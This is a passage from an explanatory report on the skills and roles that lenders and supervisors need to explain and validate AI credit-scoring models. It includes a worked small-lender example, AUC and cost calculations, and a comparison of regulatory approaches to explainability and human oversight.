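1. List every explanation it owes, with the recipient and the deadline. A lender may owe reasons to refused applicants and a validation report to its supervisor.
2. For each one, write down the hardest thing that somebody has to do. For a refusal notice, this is finding out which changes would have altered the outcome.
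3. Name the person who does it and a stand-in. The name of a department does not count.
4. Give that person a closed case, with the records and time they would normally have, and see whether they can finish the task.
5. If they cannot, establish whether they lacked skill, access, time or authority, and choose a remedy that fits.

The fourth step matters most, because job titles and confidence are poor evidence of skill. The fifth prevents wasted training, since a course can't help a validator whose vendor withholds the training data. CDBF's *Explainability of an AI system* recommends a similar process for a whole bank, in which the bank maps all its uses of AI, ranks them by how critical and how explainable they are, and later stages a mock inspection to the Swiss supervisor's standards.

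An authority can follow the same steps, but it lists the judgements it has to make, such as whether a trade secret claim is genuine or whether a bias audit used suitable data. New York's consumer department might have discovered its weakness by giving its reviewers one audit with known faults.

The table matches roles to tasks. It draws on the ICO's *Organisational roles and functions for explaining AI*, which describes what each role contributes to an explanation, and on the Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a June consultation draft that the Board finalised in October.

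| Task | Developers or vendor | Independent validator | Loan officer or case handler | Compliance staff | Senior management |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Write it | Reproduces past decisions from it | Describes how officers use the score | Check it against the law | Pays for the time it takes |
| Validation | Supply data and answer questions | Leads | Says how the model should behave | Track unresolved findings | Orders changes |
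| Refusal notices | Extract the reasons | Checks the method for choosing them | Adds the facts and handles complaints | Approve the template | Gives the case handler authority |
| Oversight of cases | Build a simple way to override | Measures whether overrides help | Decides | Check which applicants the overrides affect | Sets the time per case |
| Monitoring | Announce every update | Sets the thresholds | Reports odd cases | Inform the authority | Suspends the model |
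| Outside audit | Give access | Hands over past findings | Answers questions | Coordinate | Appoints the auditor |

The ICO accepts that one person may fill several roles in a small organisation. However, the validator's role should not be combined with others, because the Financial Stability Board considers it essential to keep testing and audit separate from development.

### What the figures on supply measure

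The figures relevant to the supply of skills measure performance or understanding, not the number of specialists. In 2024, half of British firms only partly understood their AI, and they attributed this to models made by other companies. Some of the shortage is therefore a lack of access, which more hiring would not fix. A firm would also overestimate its supply if it counted everyone with machine learning experience as qualified to read explanations. In the 2020 survey, only 5.6% of people with that experience could explain the score axis.

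New York offers a rough measure of the expertise available to authorities. Its reviewers found one problem where the Comptroller's staff found at least 17, though skill explains only part of that difference. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues wrote in 2025 that training supervisors to understand firms' explanations would be "no trivial task". The audit profession now has a competence standard for firms that certify AI management systems, but the standard does not show how many people meet it.

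A bank can calculate how many validators it needs from its own workload, but not from any of these figures. Suppose it has 40 models that each need 15 days of validation a year, or 600 days in total. If each validator has 200 working days a year for this, the bank needs three. A bank with only one can hire two more, retire some models or review the less important ones less often, but it should not simply cut the time for each model to five days.

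Some firms are training their own people to make up for missing expertise. The June draft describes large financial groups that sent board members to master classes and other staff to "AI bootcamps" meant to combine knowledge of the business with AI development skills. These firms set targets for productivity, cost and staff capacity. The case study mentions no test of whether the graduates can find a fault in a model. Staff may also lose skills they already have. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), the final version of the guidance lists workforce deskilling among the risks of AI.

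### A small lender that buys its model

Suppose a lender with 15 employees receives 1,000 applications a year and approves 800. It buys its scores from a vendor whose model consists of several hundred decision trees. It has loan officers, an IT manager and a compliance officer, but nobody trained in statistics.

Buying the model does not pass the duty to explain on to the vendor. The ICO holds that the buyer, as the organisation responsible for the personal data, has the primary responsibility for ensuring that the system can produce an explanation. (This is British guidance, which the ICO is reviewing after a change in the law.) The lender's gaps might look like this:

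| Task | Who could do it now | What is missing | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give reasons for a refusal | A loan officer can write the letter | The changes that would have altered the result | The vendor supplies them with every score |
| Validate the model | Nobody | Skill and access | An outside validator, shared with other lenders |
| Check individual cases | Loan officers | Sight of the cases the model refuses | An officer reviews every proposed refusal |
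| Monitor the results | The IT manager can count defaults | The ability to tell a fault from chance | The validator sets thresholds in advance |
| Keep records | The IT manager | The vendor's version numbers | The contract requires notice of every update |
| Stop the system | The managing director | Another way to decide | A points table, ready for use |

Half of these remedies depend on the vendor's cooperation, so the lender has to secure it in the contract. Mondaq's *The FSB’s Sound Practices For Responsible AI Adoption*, a legal analysis of the June draft, likewise tells firms to expand due diligence on vendors, contractual protections and exit planning. The points table is this lender's exit plan, and it works only if the loan officers have practised using it.

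The ICO suggests that a buyer whose product lacks built-in explainability may need a second model alongside it. A second model that only imitates the first could make matters worse, because it may give reasons the first never used. It would be safer to test the purchased model with altered applications, and to choose another vendor if the contract forbids such tests.

The ICO also expects buyers to obtain enough training and support from the vendor for their staff to understand the model. The lender can check this before signing by having the vendor explain three refusals to a loan officer, who then explains them to a friend who has never worked in lending. If the friend cannot say what each applicant should do next, the loan officer probably cannot help real applicants either.

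### What a simpler model costs

The lender could close several of these gaps at once by using the points table for everything. The main argument for readable models in high-stakes decisions is that explanations of opaque models can be unreliable. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who explained in 2019 how methods such as SHAP and LIME can misrepresent the model they describe. Rudin recommended using a model that people can read, so that the model is its own explanation. A points table also lets more people review the result, because a loan officer can recalculate a score and an applicant's adviser can check it.

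The usual objection is that readable models predict less well. Researchers often measure this with AUC, short for "area under the curve". Pick at random one borrower who repaid and one who defaulted. AUC is the probability that the model gave the better score to the one who repaid, with ties counting as half:

AUC = Pr(s_repaid > s_defaulted) + ½ Pr(s_repaid = s_defaulted)

A model that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and one that ranks every such pair correctly has an AUC of 1.

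*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) compared several models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within a year. Logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.734 and a neural network 0.792. Given 100 pairs of borrowers, each with one who defaulted and one who didn't, the regression would rank the defaulter as riskier in about 73 and the network in about 79.

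AUC covers every possible cut-off, including many that no lender would use, so the value of the difference has to be estimated at a realistic one. Suppose the lender accepts the best 80% of applicants, and the scores of good and bad borrowers follow bell curves of equal width. At the default rate in Alcarva's data, 8,000 loans would then include about 840 defaults with the regression and 715 with the network, or roughly 1.5 fewer per 100 loans. Suppose also that each default costs €4,000 and that the specialist who validates and explains the network costs €90,000 a year (both amounts are invented). The network then saves about €60 per loan, which covers the cost of the specialist only above about 1,500 loans a year, and the small lender makes 800. A bank that makes 100,000 would give up about €6 million a year by keeping the regression, and could employ a whole validation team for much less.

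The gap in other data could be smaller. Logistic regression is only one kind of readable model, and additive models, another kind, often match the best results on data in tables. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also mention a 2023 report in which OSFI and the Global Risk Institute doubt that complex models always predict better. One large bank described in the Financial Stability Board's draft built a machine learning model for its trading business, expecting it to beat the existing model, but it did not do so consistently in tests. A lender should therefore ask a vendor to demonstrate a complex model's advantage on the lender's own recent loans before paying for the model.

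Readability also does not make a model fair. In Alcarva's study, the regression did not use sensitive characteristics, yet its disparate-impact ratio for a marginalised group was 0.67. This ratio compares approval rates, like the impact ratio in New York's hiring audits. The network's ratio was worse, at 0.58, but a technique that trains a model to hide group membership in its output raised the ratio to 0.84 with an AUC of 0.765. The adjusted model was therefore fairer by this measure and more accurate than the plain regression. Reweighting the training data raised the ratio to 0.85 and reduced AUC by only 0.011. Both adjustments require a specialist, and Amsterdam's experience with reweighting shows that such gains can disappear in live use.

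### Limits, tests and outside help

A lender that keeps the complex model can restrict what the model decides. The June draft describes an insurer that bought a language model from a vendor that admitted it did not fully understand how the model produces its outputs. The insurer gave the model to only some of its claims staff, required a qualified person to check the output before use, and let no output go directly to customers.

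The small lender could let the model approve applications but leave refusals to an officer. If the model proposes 200 refusals a year and the officer spends 40 minutes on each, the work takes about 19 days. A lender with 100,000 applications and the same refusal rate would need about nine full-time officers, so the review is easier for the small lender to staff. The officer should assess each application before seeing the score, because people often follow a model's bad advice once they have seen it. This review would catch someone else's missed payments in the applicant's file, but not bad loans that the model approves.

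Testing and monitoring can partly replace an understanding of a model's inner workings. In another example from the draft, a retail lender could not follow a machine learning model with hundreds of features. It asked its consumer law experts to review the inputs and dropped some that correlated with protected characteristics. It also set a higher performance standard, planned frequent monitoring and kept the old model running for comparison. The lender still needs someone who can extract the reasons for a refusal.

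Pérez-Cruz and colleagues add "circuit breakers", which stop a model automatically in extreme or unexpected conditions. The small lender could have its software send all applications to officers if the weekly approval rate falls outside a set range. An expert has to choose the range, but the software can then enforce it without the expert's help.

Lenders that share an expert can also pool their data, which may help them more. For a lender with 800 loans and a predicted default rate of 8%, the actual rate has to differ by about 1.9 percentage points before the gap reaches two standard errors. Ten lenders using the same model, with 8,000 loans between them, could detect a gap of about 0.6 points. The validator would still have to check each lender separately, because a model that works for teachers in one city may fail for farmers elsewhere. Relying on one person is also risky, because that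 person's blind spot would affect all ten lenders.

Supervisors are also trying to pool tools. In Project Noor, the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements is working with authorities from Hong Kong, Britain and Saudi Arabia on a prototype that would let supervisors examine banks' models independently. According to the Financial Stability Board, it will turn complex model logic into plain language and intuitive visuals. Supervisors would benefit from not relying on a bank's own charts, but they could misread the new charts in the same ways as the data scientists who missed the spike at age 38.

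Finally, a lender or court can refer a disputed decision to a qualified body, such as the neutral one that Langenbucher and Bauer propose for credit scores. This reserves scarce expertise for decisions that somebody contests. The body would need the stored application and the version of the model that made the decision, so the lender would still have to keep both. Referral does not help people who never complain, including those who do not realise that the lender used the wrong data.

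### How much understanding authorities require

Authorities disagree about whether good test results can make up for a lack of understanding. The strictest position that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report is that of the Emirati central bank, which bars firms from using vendor models they do not fully understand. Read literally, this rule would exclude every large language model, since even the developers do not fully understand how these models work. One advantage of the rule is that firms cannot use a vendor's secrecy as an excuse. It also gives vendors a reason to disclose more if enough of their customers are subject to it.

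Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would be more flexible. Their 2025 paper gives their own views, although it appeared in a series from the Financial Stability Institute, a part of the Bank for International Settlements that supports supervisors. They call it somewhat ironic that when guidelines tighten with risk, explainability matters most for the least explainable models. CDBF goes further and concludes that the guidelines, read strictly, effectively prohibit the most advanced models.

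That outcome is less paradoxical than it sounds, because a rule that adjusts to risk should be hardest to satisfy where a hidden error would do the most harm. It becomes a problem only if the prohibited model is much better than the permitted one, and the paper proposes an exemption for that case. A firm could use a model that falls short of the explainability standard if the model performs "unambiguously and significantly" better than simpler ones, the shortfall is limited and the firm adds safeguards. These include frequent tests, some by outsiders, of whether results are stable and repeatable, and readiness to withdraw the model quickly. For calculating the capital that a bank must hold, the paper suggests allowing such models only for certain risks or limiting how far they can reduce the total.

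The word "limited" is the weak point. CDBF also advises caution about this condition, and it is hard to see how a firm would measure it, because a firm that does not understand its model cannot easily tell how much it is missing. The performance condition is easier to check, since comparing defaults takes only statistics, but the paper does not say whether an improvement such as the one from 0.734 to 0.792 would be enough.

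The Financial Stability Board's draft takes a similar approach to safeguards and is clearer about what should happen if they fail. If extra controls cannot bring the risk within the institution's limits, the institution should consider a more explainable model, "even if performance is inferior". Under the draft, better predictions may justify an opaque model for detecting some kinds of fraud, whereas credit decisions may warrant more explainability. But each institution sets its own limits, so one that accepts a lot of risk might never need to consider a more explainable model.

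The final guidance of 15 October remains voluntary and keeps the preference for explainable models where appropriate, with additional controls elsewhere, according to DIGIT. The main changes concern agents. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that firms should now define when an agent must ask a person for approval. The Board also replaced a recommendation to treat AI as "synthetic employees" with a warning that agents do not reason like humans. This correction is useful for planning oversight, because experience of supervising staff may be a poor guide to the mistakes an agent will make.

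IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, published guidance for supervisors in May. Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026) says it is non-binding and covers every type of AI system, from traditional machine learning to agents. The guidance is about securities firms, not lenders, but it deals more directly with people's competence. According to a summary on Mondaq, supervisors may ask whether a firm has the knowledge and resources to test, maintain and monitor its systems, and whether the people overseeing a system know enough about its design and limits to do so effectively.

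The toolkit also grades human involvement by what the system does if nobody intervenes. A system with a "human in the loop" acts only if a person approves, one with a "human on the loop" acts unless a person objects, and one with a "human out of the loop" acts without anyone's involvement. On this scale, the bank that refused the roof loan had nobody in the loop for scores below 160, even though it employed loan officers to decide on scores just above that.

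The small lender would face different requirements under each of these approaches. Under the Emirati rule, it could not use its vendor's model. Under the exemption that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose, it would have to show that the model was much better than a points table, which it could not do without the shared validator. The Financial Stability Board would let it apply lighter controls because of its size, though its credit decisions matter just as much to applicants as a large lender's do. Until it finds a validator, the points table is the only option its own staff can check.
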